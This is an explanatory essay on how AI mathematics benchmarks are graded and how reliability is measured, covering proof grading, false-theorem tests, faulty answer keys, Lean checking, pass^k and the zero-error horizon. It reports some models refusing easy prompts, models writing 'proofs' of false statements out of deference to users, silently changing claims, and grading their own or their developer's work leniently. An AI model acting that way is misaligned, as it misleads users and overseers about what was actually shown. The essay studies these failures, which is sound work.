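Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on AIME 2026 but earned less than half the marks for olympiad proofs. GPT-5.5 now has both a high final-answer score and the ability to write such proofs. The proof test has only six problems, each worth about 17% of the total, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using such small sets to rank models. Still, the gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 on proofs is almost three problems, while their final-answer scores are four points apart.

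In 2025, the organisers of the Putnam, a competition for university students, had their own jury grade solutions written by AI models. The graders knew that the solutions came from AI but not from which model. An open-weight DeepSeek model, run in a set-up designed for proofs, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants.

### Models as proof graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so testers have tried using models as graders, with poor early results. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the USAMO solutions, it gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human experts gave them 0.9. The stronger o4-mini came closer to the experts' scores but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

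For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues used three models as a jury, usually took the lowest of their grades, and then reviewed every solution by hand. The review changed the totals by less than one point for the three models they compared in detail. A single judge could be much less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude's solutions 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after human review. GPT-5.4 alone, however, came very close to the human totals.

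The jury's agreement with the human reviewers is a little less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations first. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions contained pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error, so any mistake that all three judges missed would have stayed in the final grades.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, set a harder test by planting errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. They made 48 flawed solutions, with subtle faults such as the use of a lemma without justification. They compared grades with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences most:

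κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions that got grade i from one grader and j from the other, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Giving 7 points to a proof that deserves 0 counts 49 times as much as a one-point error.

Two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models' agreement with the human grades. The experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 85% of the time. The planted errors were chosen to be hard to spot, so model graders may do better on ordinary solutions. But a proof score based on one model's judgement needs more caution than an AIME score, which comes from comparing whole numbers.

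### False theorems

Benchmark questions normally have an answer, so a model that always gives one loses no marks for failing to spot flawed questions. But mathematicians often work on statements that may turn out to be false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how models handle such statements.

The team collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5 mini turn each into a plausible but false statement. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with given corners. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. An IMO medallist improved the wording and removed versions that were meaningless or too easily recognised as false. This left 504 false theorems, 183 made from final-answer problems and 321 from proof problems.

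GPT-5, the best of the ten models, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A response also counted as a success if it proved the original theorem without refuting the false version.

The models failed partly because the mathematics was too hard for them. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original, but only 21.5% when it could. The second figure is more worrying because the model evidently had the skill to solve those problems. Deference to the user seems to explain some of the rest. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it reduced its rate of false proofs by 34 percentage points.

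The same research group now runs a harder version, BrokenArXiv, built from recent mathematics papers on arXiv. Since August 2026 it has used claims that a new paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture, and the group prompts the model to try to prove them. A model gets 3 points for identifying the claim as false, 2 for admitting that it has no complete proof or has changed the claim, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and 0 for saying it has proved the original claim. A model that changes the claim into something the paper still contradicts gets at most 1.

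On this scale, a model that always said it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7%. The table gives results from October 2026 alongside results on ArXivMath, a final-answer benchmark that the group builds from recent papers.

| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |

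Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on final answers but far worse on false claims. Its average of 39.8% on false claims is about 1.2 points out of 3, so at least 40% of its responses must have scored 0 or 1. Someone choosing a model to check conjectures would not see this weakness in the ArXivMath column.

The best models now rarely present a false proof or a wrong answer as correct. On the August questions, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed to prove a false statement. The model identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. The scoring rule gives these responses about 82%, and the missing 18% comes entirely from the 91 that didn't find the refutation. On ArXivMath, the same model got 13 final answers wrong and presented all of them as guesses.

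### Questions with no answer

An ill-posed question may contradict itself, omit an assumption or allow several answers, so there is nothing definite to prove or refute. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 99 such questions from problems that mathematicians submitted for a new benchmark and reviewers rejected. A model gets credit only if it points out the flaw.

GLM-5, an open-weight model, did best on the flawed problems with 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. On the benchmark's valid research-level problems, GLM-5 scored only 9.6%, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, so noticing flawed questions doesn't simply follow from solving hard ones. Letting models reason longer improved their scores on the valid problems but had no similar effect on the flawed ones. These models came out between mid-2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better,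 as they do on BrokenArXiv, but admitting that a proof is out of reach is easier than finding what is wrong with a question.

An ordinary benchmark can penalise a model for correctly responding that a problem lacks information. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, includes one that asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" without showing a figure. GPT-5's response was a request for the missing diagram, which the automatic judge marked as wrong because the answer key gave 23. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found 28 problems on which GPT-5's response correctly identified missing information. One judge marked all 28 responses as wrong, and another marked 27 of them as wrong.

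### How to read a score of 98% when 2% of the keys are wrong

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 20 of the keys are wrong. A perfect solver matches the 980 correct keys and scores 98%. But a model could also score 98% with only 960 right answers, if it gave the same wrong answer as the key on the other 20 faulty questions. It might have memorised the keys, or it might make the same mistake as the person who wrote them. The share of questions it really answers correctly can therefore be anything from 96% to 100%. In general, for a score s and a share w of wrong keys,

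s − w ≤ true accuracy ≤ s + w

with an upper limit of 100%.

If the wrong keys are random typing errors, a model that hasn't seen them will almost never match them, so a score of 98% means the model is close to perfect. A score of 99% would be a warning sign, because the model must have matched at least ten wrong keys. The score alone can't show whether a model that got 98% is perfect, but a person can find out by checking the 20 questions it missed. If all 20 have wrong keys, the model made no mistakes on the questions with correct keys.

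In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions in 15 saturated benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They corrected wrong keys, removed contradictory or ambiguous questions, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%. The method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

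Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions from a sample of 300 in GSM8K and corrected the answer key for one more. One of the removed questions starts with ten stalls of cows and later mentions "each of the twenty stalls". These changes affected 9% of the sample, far above the 2% that Cobbe and colleagues had estimated for serious errors, though Vendrow and colleagues also give a figure of 5% for GSM8K. Their standard was stricter, since they counted ambiguous questions as flawed even when an obvious reading led to the answer in the key. The models evidently found that reading most of the time, because cleaning the sample removed only about five errors per model.

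Before the cleaning, the models made an average of 10.1 errors on the GSM8K sample, and afterwards they made 5.2. So about half of the apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark and the rest were real, although people often assume that the last few percent on a saturated test are just noise. Errors in the benchmark accounted for 77% of the apparent failures on SVAMP, a collection of varied word problems, but only 5% on a set of high-school questions.

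None of the 24 models tested in early 2025 was perfect on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions. The best, including DeepSeek-R1, made one error, and the worst made 19. Some of the real errors had a pattern that researchers would have missed if they had retired the benchmark once models scored 95%. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 and got 737. It then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus, even though 737 is a whole number. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

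### Harder questions have more faulty keys

Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem when testers pick the questions that models fail. In the example with 1,000 questions, a model that solves 98% of the 980 with correct keys fails about 20 of them, and it also appears to fail most of the 20 with wrong keys. About half the questions in a benchmark made from those failures would therefore have wrong keys, compared with 2% in the original test.

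Dekoninck and colleagues built Apex, a set of 2025 competition problems that the leading models couldn't solve. At a late stage they had 24 problems, and they kept 12 after checking the questions and solutions more carefully.

Omni-MATH had many defects too. A mathematician on the team of Ballon and colleagues read all 4,428 problems twice and edited 647 (14.6%) to produce Omni-MATH-2. This is the most quoted figure, but it exaggerates the defects because many of the edits only repaired formatting. The more serious defects are among the 247 problems that the team set aside because they can't be graded properly by comparing answers with a key. These include 115 that ask for a proof and 54 that ask for an estimate. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't equal the exact value.

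The team next compared two automatic judges on the remaining 4,181 problems and found that they ranked different models first. The judges were GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a small model that the original benchmark's creators trained to grade answers. Omni-Judge put Kimi K2 Thinking first with 87.0% and gave Gemini 3 Pro 83.4%. GPT-5 mini gave Kimi nearly the same score, 86.9%, but put Gemini first with 89.9%.

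Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5, to find out which judge was right. In the cases without a faulty question or key, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. That figure applies only to disagreements, which made up 8% of all answers. Omni-Judge's mistake was usually to treat two equal expressions as different. In one case the key was 1/2 + √93/6 and the model had written (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

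A better judge doesn't help when the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family of pairs. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it followed its instructions to treat the key as correct, while Omni-Judge marked it right because it did not detect that the key left pairs out. Of the 100 disagreements, 11 involved a wrong or incomplete key.

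Comparing a model's answer with the answer key has since become a fairly minor source of error. In August 2026, MathArena replaced its rule-based program for comparing answers with a language model. The new grader was correct on 99.65% of responses across all earlier editions of ArXivMath. Some answer keys are still wrong, and finding those errors requires someone to solve the problem again.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

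Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a proof passes, the formal statement is proved, with no need for an answer key or human grader. The checker rejects any attempted proof of a false theorem, and neither a confident tone nor a pattern in small cases is enough to pass.

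The checker doesn't know what the statement was supposed to mean. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, it can be written like this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

If someone leaves out `q.Prime` when translating Goldbach's conjecture into Lean, the statement requires only one of the two numbers to be prime. It is then trivially true, because every even number above 2 is 2 plus another number. Lean would accept a short proof of this statement, but that would not prove Goldbach's conjecture. A translation can also contain contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable.

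MathArena's Lean benchmark, ArXivLean, has two safeguards. A program called Comparator checks that the model hasn't altered the statement it had to prove, and a team member experienced in Lean judges whether each formal statement matches the claim in the original paper.

Failure in Lean is also harder to interpret than success. A model may be able to produce a valid proof in ordinary mathematical language but not in Lean, and a small error makes the whole attempt fail. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the 53 statements in ArXivLean and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%, although Sol was well ahead on final answers. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus benefits from being better at programming. The difference is only six statements, so it could also be due to chance.

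The score also depends heavily on which theorems the testers include. The reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean, so the test omits large parts of current mathematics. Without this selection, models score close to zero. A model's 47.2% is solid evidence about the 25 statements it proved, provided the translations are right, but much weaker evidence about research mathematics in general.

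## How a high average hides unreliable answers to easy questions

Even with a correct answer key and a careful grader, an average doesn't show where a model's errors fall. They may all be in one topic. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2026) cites an analysis of MATH in which the overall score was 54% but topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%. A model may also miss a problem on one attempt and solve it on another, as GPT-5 does with the hardest AIME problems.

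### Two models that score 97%

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions many times, and both average 97%. Model A always gets the same 97 questions right and the same three wrong. Model B can solve every question but has a 3% chance of a slip each time. Asking each question several times separates them. If pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i on one attempt, and attempts are independent, then

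pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average of pᵢ^k

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | 97% | over 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 97% | 88.5% |

For any model with an average of p, pass^k lies between p^k, as with Model B, and p, as with Model A.

Which model is better depends on the use. Model B can get any question wrong, and someone who gives it 23 questions has about an even chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 99.7%. Repeating a question doesn't help Model A. Its user has to know which three questions to avoid, though the answer keys for some of those three may be wrong.

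A tester doesn't know pᵢ and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If c of a model's n answers to a question are right, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets five out of six right. Any four of the six answers include a right one, so pass@4 is 100%. Of the 15 ways to choose four answers, only five avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 is 33%. A single slip in six tries therefore costs two thirds of the credit for that question.

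### How much a run of right answers proves

A model that gets a question right six times out of six has an estimated pass^4 of 100%, but its true error rate may still be high. If it makes an error with probability e on each attempt, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)^n. The largest e that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

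If a model answers n questions without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 right answers and no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without an error. The approximation is poor for very short runs. For six right answers, it gives a limit of 50%, while the exact limit is 39%.

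The bound holds only if the attempts are independent, the questions are a random sample of those the model will face later, the tester decides on n in advance, and the grader catches every error. Attempts are not independent if the software always picks the most probable next token. Asking the same question 3,000 times then gives the same answer 3,000 times and provides no more evidence than asking once. A single error loosens the bound to about 4.7/n. Even a perfect score on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K would be consistent with an error rate of about 0.2% on similar questions.

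### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that scores models on whether they answer correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed question and three variants that keep its logic but change the names, the order or the picture. In one family, the model sees words in coloured letters and has to list, for example, the colour of the third letter of each word. More than half the families include images. The team ran each prompt six times, without search, code or other tools.

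The scores for a whole family combine those of its four prompts:

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@k₁)(1 − pass@k₂)(1 − pass@k₃)(1 − pass@k₄)

family pass^k = pass^k₁ × pass^k₂ × pass^k₃ × pass^k₄

The small numbers refer to the four prompts. With k = 4, each family has 16 answers, four per prompt. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of them is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all of them are. If a model gets three of the prompts right every time and the fourth five times out of six, its family pass@4 is 100% and its family pass^4 is 33%.

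The table gives results for nine of the 18 models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort. The last two columns split the family score by type of question.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Maths and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
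| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on single attempts but average only 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences between models also grow, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on whole families. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which occurred only with Anthropic's models. If the team had counted refusals and cut-off answers as correct, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

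*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 28 November the live leaderboard on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, had the same order as the launch report, with GPT-6.2 Astra first. The article also says that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", which is a misreading. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer 2.2% of the time. The 7.6% figure is the share of families it failed, and one wrong answer among 16 is enough to fail a family.

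### Slips and repeated failures

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% average and its 92.4% family score comes mostly from prompts it fails consistently, rather than from random slips like Model B's. If its errors had been random and equally likely on every prompt, its pass^4 would have been 0.978^4, or 91.5%. It was 97.5%, almost the highest value possible with that average. The model gave about 73 wrong answers out of 3,264, which is what it would give if it failed 12 prompts every time and always answered the others correctly. Its family score is lower mainly because those prompts are scattered over different families, and one failed prompt is enough to fail a family of four.

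GPT-6 Luna fails some prompts consistently and others only sometimes. It averaged 74.8%, so its pass^4 could have been anywhere from 31% to 75%, and it was 60.9%. Across all 18 models, the team attributes about half of the shortfall on families to prompts that a model failed all six times and half to prompts that it failed only sometimes.

The team concludes that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying capability, since the top 12 models have a family pass@4 of at least 99.3%. I don't think that figure alone supports the conclusion, because a model scores 100% if it reliably solves one prompt in each family, even if it always fails the other three. On single prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9%, hardly better than its pass@1, so when it failed a prompt, further attempts almost never succeeded.

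The distribution of failures within families is better evidence. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one prompt, while the model got the other three right all 18 times. A model that couldn't count or read colours at all would fail the other prompts too. So these models have the general skill, but some detail of a particular prompt makes them fail, and it is often the same prompt for different companies' models. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. A faulty answer key could produce this pattern, but the family had passed a manual check for ambiguity.

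### Arithmetic, symbols and pictures

Most of the wrong answers have little to do with mathematics. A language model that sorted the errors by cause attributed 73% of them to vision, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a second model attributed 72%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model, scored 93.3% on the maths and symbol families and 47.9% on the vision families. A reader who saw only its overall score of 68.9% would badly underestimate how reliably it handles text.

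The best models are nearly perfect on the maths and symbols group, which has 40 families. Thirteen of these test whether models follow strict instructions, such as a ban on certain words, and others involve sorting lists or reversing strings. Only three families, or 12 prompts, are plain arithmetic. That is too few to show how reliably a model does sums, so the 98.3% score is better described as evidence of how well models follow rules in short texts.

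The weaker models show more clearly how a model can fail at a procedure it is able to carry out. The team counted 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them in the companies' smallest models. In 42 of these cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer, as QwQ did on one USAMO problem.

### Questions that models had failed

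The team selected prompts that models had failed on, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, and the same is true of Jia and Liang's added sentences. The team kept a seed only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it.

This way of selecting questions most lowers the scores of the models used to select them. GPT-5.5, one of those five models, scored 51.7% on families at its highest effort, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of that improvement is real, but some arises because the team picked questions that GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries had just failed, partly by bad luck. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so their scores are less biased in this way.

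The selection also gathered faulty questions, as happened when MathArena looked for problems that no model could solve. Four people tried each seed, and the 251 families whose seed at least three of them answered correctly passed. A closer check then removed 115 of these families for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the logic. The team released 112 of the final prompts and keeps the other 432 private.

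The people worked without a calculator and usually needed about a minute per question. They answered 90.8% of the seeds that stayed in the benchmark correctly, so people make some mistakes even on "easy" questions. If those mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, a person would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the models' 92.4%, because nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question four times, and a person answering repeatedly might remember the answer or start checking more carefully. But the benchmark provides no evidence that people would do better than the best models on the strict measure.

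People and models make different mistakes. Before the team removed the seeds that too many people failed, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and symbols (76%). When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one. On the final seeds, the models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% on maths and symbols and 83% on vision.

### The zero-error horizon

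Instead of sampling easy questions, a tester can try all of them, starting with the smallest. In January 2026 Sato, who had reported GPT-5.2's wrong answer about the string 11000, proposed the zero-error horizon as a measure for this. The tester fixes the model, the kind of problem and the exact prompt, then gives the model every problem of size 1, every problem of size 2 and so on until it makes an error:

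horizon = the largest n for which the model solves every problem of size 1 to n

By definition, the software always picks the most probable token, so the model gives only one answer to each problem. For multiplication, a problem's size is the larger of its two factors, so a horizon of 126 means that the model got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products right and made at least one error when the larger factor was 127. The table gives GPT-5.2's results when the prompt asked for only the answer.

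| Task | Horizon | First failure | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of ones even or odd? | 4 | 11000 | even | odd |
| Do the brackets match up? | 10 | a string of 11 brackets | no | yes |
| Fewest colours for a network | 4 | five points, four links | 2 | 3 |

The bracket string is a run of opening brackets followed by a run of closing ones. Its 11 brackets can't all be paired, because 11 is odd. In the last task, the model has to say how many colours are needed to colour the points so that no two linked points share a colour.

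These horizons rest on very different amounts of evidence. There are only 30 strings of zeros and ones with up to four digits, so a horizon of 4 means 30 right answers. For brackets, there are 2,046 strings of up to ten characters. The brackets match up in only 64 of these, so a program that always answered "no" would score 96.9% on the full set. Its horizon would be only 1, because it would fail on the first matching pair. A program with no skill can therefore get a high average on such a lopsided set of problems, but its low horizon makes the failure obvious.

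Exhaustive testing also finds rare errors that a sample would probably miss. If 127 × 82 were GPT-5.2's only error among the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127, a random sample of 1,000 would include it about 6% of the time.

The measurement takes a lot of computation. To establish a horizon of 40 for strings of zeros and ones, a tester would need about 2.2 trillion questions. Sato describes shortcuts, such as processing the shared beginning of many questions only once, that made the measurement up to about 11 times as fast on small models, but that helps only modestly when the number of questions grows so quickly. Sato argues that the measure can't saturate as a fixed benchmark does, because the range of questions grows as the model improves. That holds for multiplication, where doubling the horizon takes four times as many questions, but on the string tasks the tester runs out of computing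 power long before the model has to be perfect.

### Equal accuracy, different horizons

Sato then tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on multiplication. Since the models are open-weight, others can repeat the tests exactly. The last column gives the range of horizons across five differently worded prompts.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Horizon, standard prompt | Horizon, five prompts |
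|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 55.0% | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 1.5B | 75.9% | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| 3B | 79.3% | 15 | 9 to 15 |
| 7B | 93.2% | 22 | 21 to 22 |
| 14B | 97.1% | 26 | 26 to 43 |
| 32B | 98.6% | 33 | 33 to 46 |
| 72B | 98.6% | 42 | 40 to 45 |

The two largest models both scored 98.6%, with 140 and 141 errors among the 9,801 products. But the 32B model first failed at 34 × 29, while the 72B model made no error until one of the factors was 43. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that the larger model is more reliable for products of numbers up to 40.

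The errors of both models are far from random. If the 32B model's 140 errors had been scattered at random over the table, its horizon would most likely have been around 7, and the chance of reaching 33 would have been less than one in ten million. Sato attributes this pattern to a shift from memorised products, with gaps in random places, to a procedure like long multiplication, which goes wrong mainly on hard cases. I find this only partly convincing. Small numbers are much more common in text, so a model that had memorised products would also have its gaps mostly among the larger ones, and its horizon could grow with more training.

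A more direct measurement is the correlation between how often a product appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and whether the model gets it right. It falls from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. The raw figures exaggerate the change because, as with GPT-J-6B's frequency gap, few errors leave little room for a correlation. The largest model makes 141 errors, which limits its correlation to roughly 0.21, compared with 0.86 for the smallest model. As a share of the maximum, the correlation falls from about 31% to 18%, a much smaller decline.

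The other measurement concerns the wrong answers. For 34 × 29 the 32B model answered 1,006 instead of 986. It was off by exactly 20, the sort of mistake a person makes by mishandling a carry. The 1.5B model answered 42 for 1 × 21, as if it had looked up the wrong entry in a table. The share of errors that were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. The smallest model answers 2 for 1 × 1, so a share of 58% isn't a reliable sign that a model follows the rules of multiplication. But the rise with size fits a gradual shift toward following those rules, as does the finding that products that involve carrying were a relatively bigger obstacle for the larger models.

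### One slip, or another prompt

A single error on a product of size 10 would lower a model's horizon from 100 to 9. Sato accepts that the measure is unstable but argues that an alarm should be sensitive. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task, but the instability makes the horizon a poor way to rank models. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-3B has a lower horizon than the 1.5B model, although it gets more products right.

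Different wording can even reverse the comparison between the two largest models. With a prompt that described the model as a calculator, the 32B model had a horizon of 46 and the 72B model had 40. The headline contrast between 33 and 42 therefore depends partly on the choice of prompt. For critical uses, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and taking the lowest result, which gives 33 and 40 for these two models and puts all seven models almost in order of size. Five prompts are still a small sample of the ways people might ask, and a model's horizon could be even lower in the middle of a long conversation.

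A horizon is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can fail than that it is reliable. The error on 127 × 82 proves that GPT-5.2 can fail with three-digit numbers, but the 15,876 correct answers before it show only that the model succeeds with that one prompt.

### Written reasoning and calculators

The prompt required GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer. Most people would want scratch paper for 127 × 82, so answering this way requires mental arithmetic that few people could do. But a person can see at a glance that the string 11000 has two ones.

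*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much written reasoning can matter for newer models on similar tasks, although it doesn't repeat Sato's tests. At low effort, where some models write very little before answering, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the families for maths and symbols fell from 98.3% to 57.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Their vision scores fell much less, from 90.2% to 83.7% and from 69.9% to 66.8% respectively. On this evidence, a test that forbids written steps can make a model look much less reliable with symbols than it is in normal use.

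The effect varies by model. The older GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on maths and symbols at high effort and 91.7% at low effort. At low effort it still wrote 65 tokens of reasoning on average over the whole benchmark, compared with 14 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A few dozen tokens may be enough for questions this short.

When Sato used the ChatGPT web interface to ask about the brackets in January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often got them wrong too. This answers the objection for one task, but only loosely, because the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or errors. Users also don't always control how much a model reasons. If the software classifies a question as easy and answers immediately, the horizon without written steps applies.

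Such small calculations also matter because a model does many of them, each in a single step, in a long solution to a competition problem. Sato points out that an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A model can reduce this risk by splitting a calculation such as 127 × 82 into 127 × 80 and 127 × 2, which brings each step closer to what it does reliably.

A calculator removes the multiplication errors. Sato grants that a model with such a tool may have an infinite horizon, and a few lines of code would also count the ones, match the brackets and colour the network. But Sato replies that the model first has to decide to use the tool, and may not do so for a sum that looks easy. It also has to copy the numbers correctly and use the result properly. These are real sources of error, but the paper doesn't measure how often they occur, so its horizons describe the model alone and may be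 a poor guide to a product in which the model can run code. *Humanity's First Exam* also forbade tools, but a calculator would do little to prevent most of the errors it found, such as miscounting the keys in a photograph when some are hidden behind others.

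## Tests of single elementary skills such as counting and following steps

Questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy for people, but they usually require several skills at once, such as reading an instruction, finding a letter and naming its colour. When a model fails, a tester has to guess which skill was missing. A controlled probe avoids this by isolating one skill and varying one factor at a time.

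A good test of an elementary skill needs no background knowledge, so a failure can't come from a fact the model never learned. A single number, such as the length of a list, sets the difficulty, and the tester can raise it until the model fails. A program can generate unlimited new items with correct answers, which removes most worries about leaked questions and wrong answer keys. Sato's multiplication tables, which gave the zero-error horizon, come close to this design.

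The drawback of these tests is that a skill such as counting the letter a has little practical use on its own. A result matters beyond the test only if other tasks require the skill or if the failure shows how models handle numbers, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### How far models can count

Dai and Fan chose identical items because each one adds one to the total without showing what the total is, so the model can't look up the answer in the text. They prompted each model to return a single integer and gave it no tools. They started with one item, asked about each length once in ascending order, and accepted only the exact number, so a model with only a rough idea of the length gets almost no credit.

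The 205 models include GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Many ran with reasoning both on and off, which gives 296 measurements.

A model's first mistake turned out to be a poor guide to its limit. In 284 of the measurements, the model still gave exact answers at lengths above its first error. Dai and Fan therefore fit a boundary to the whole record. They assume that the model is right at a rate p₁ up to length k and at a lower rate p₂ beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. Each possible k gets a log-likelihood, which measures how well that cut explains the record:

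ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here n is the number of lengths tested, c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of right answers before and after the cut, p₁ = c₁/k, and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The counting capacity is the k with the highest value. It counts as a real boundary only if that value exceeds the value for a single rate over the whole record by more than ln n.

Suppose a model counts correctly for 1 to 12 items, except 7, and incorrectly for 13 to 20, except 15. The best cut is at 12, where the log-likelihood ℓ is −6.5. Using a single accuracy of 12 in 20 for the whole range gives −13.5. The improvement of 7 exceeds ln 20, which is about 3, so the counting capacity is 12. The zero-error horizon would be 6, because the first error is at 7.

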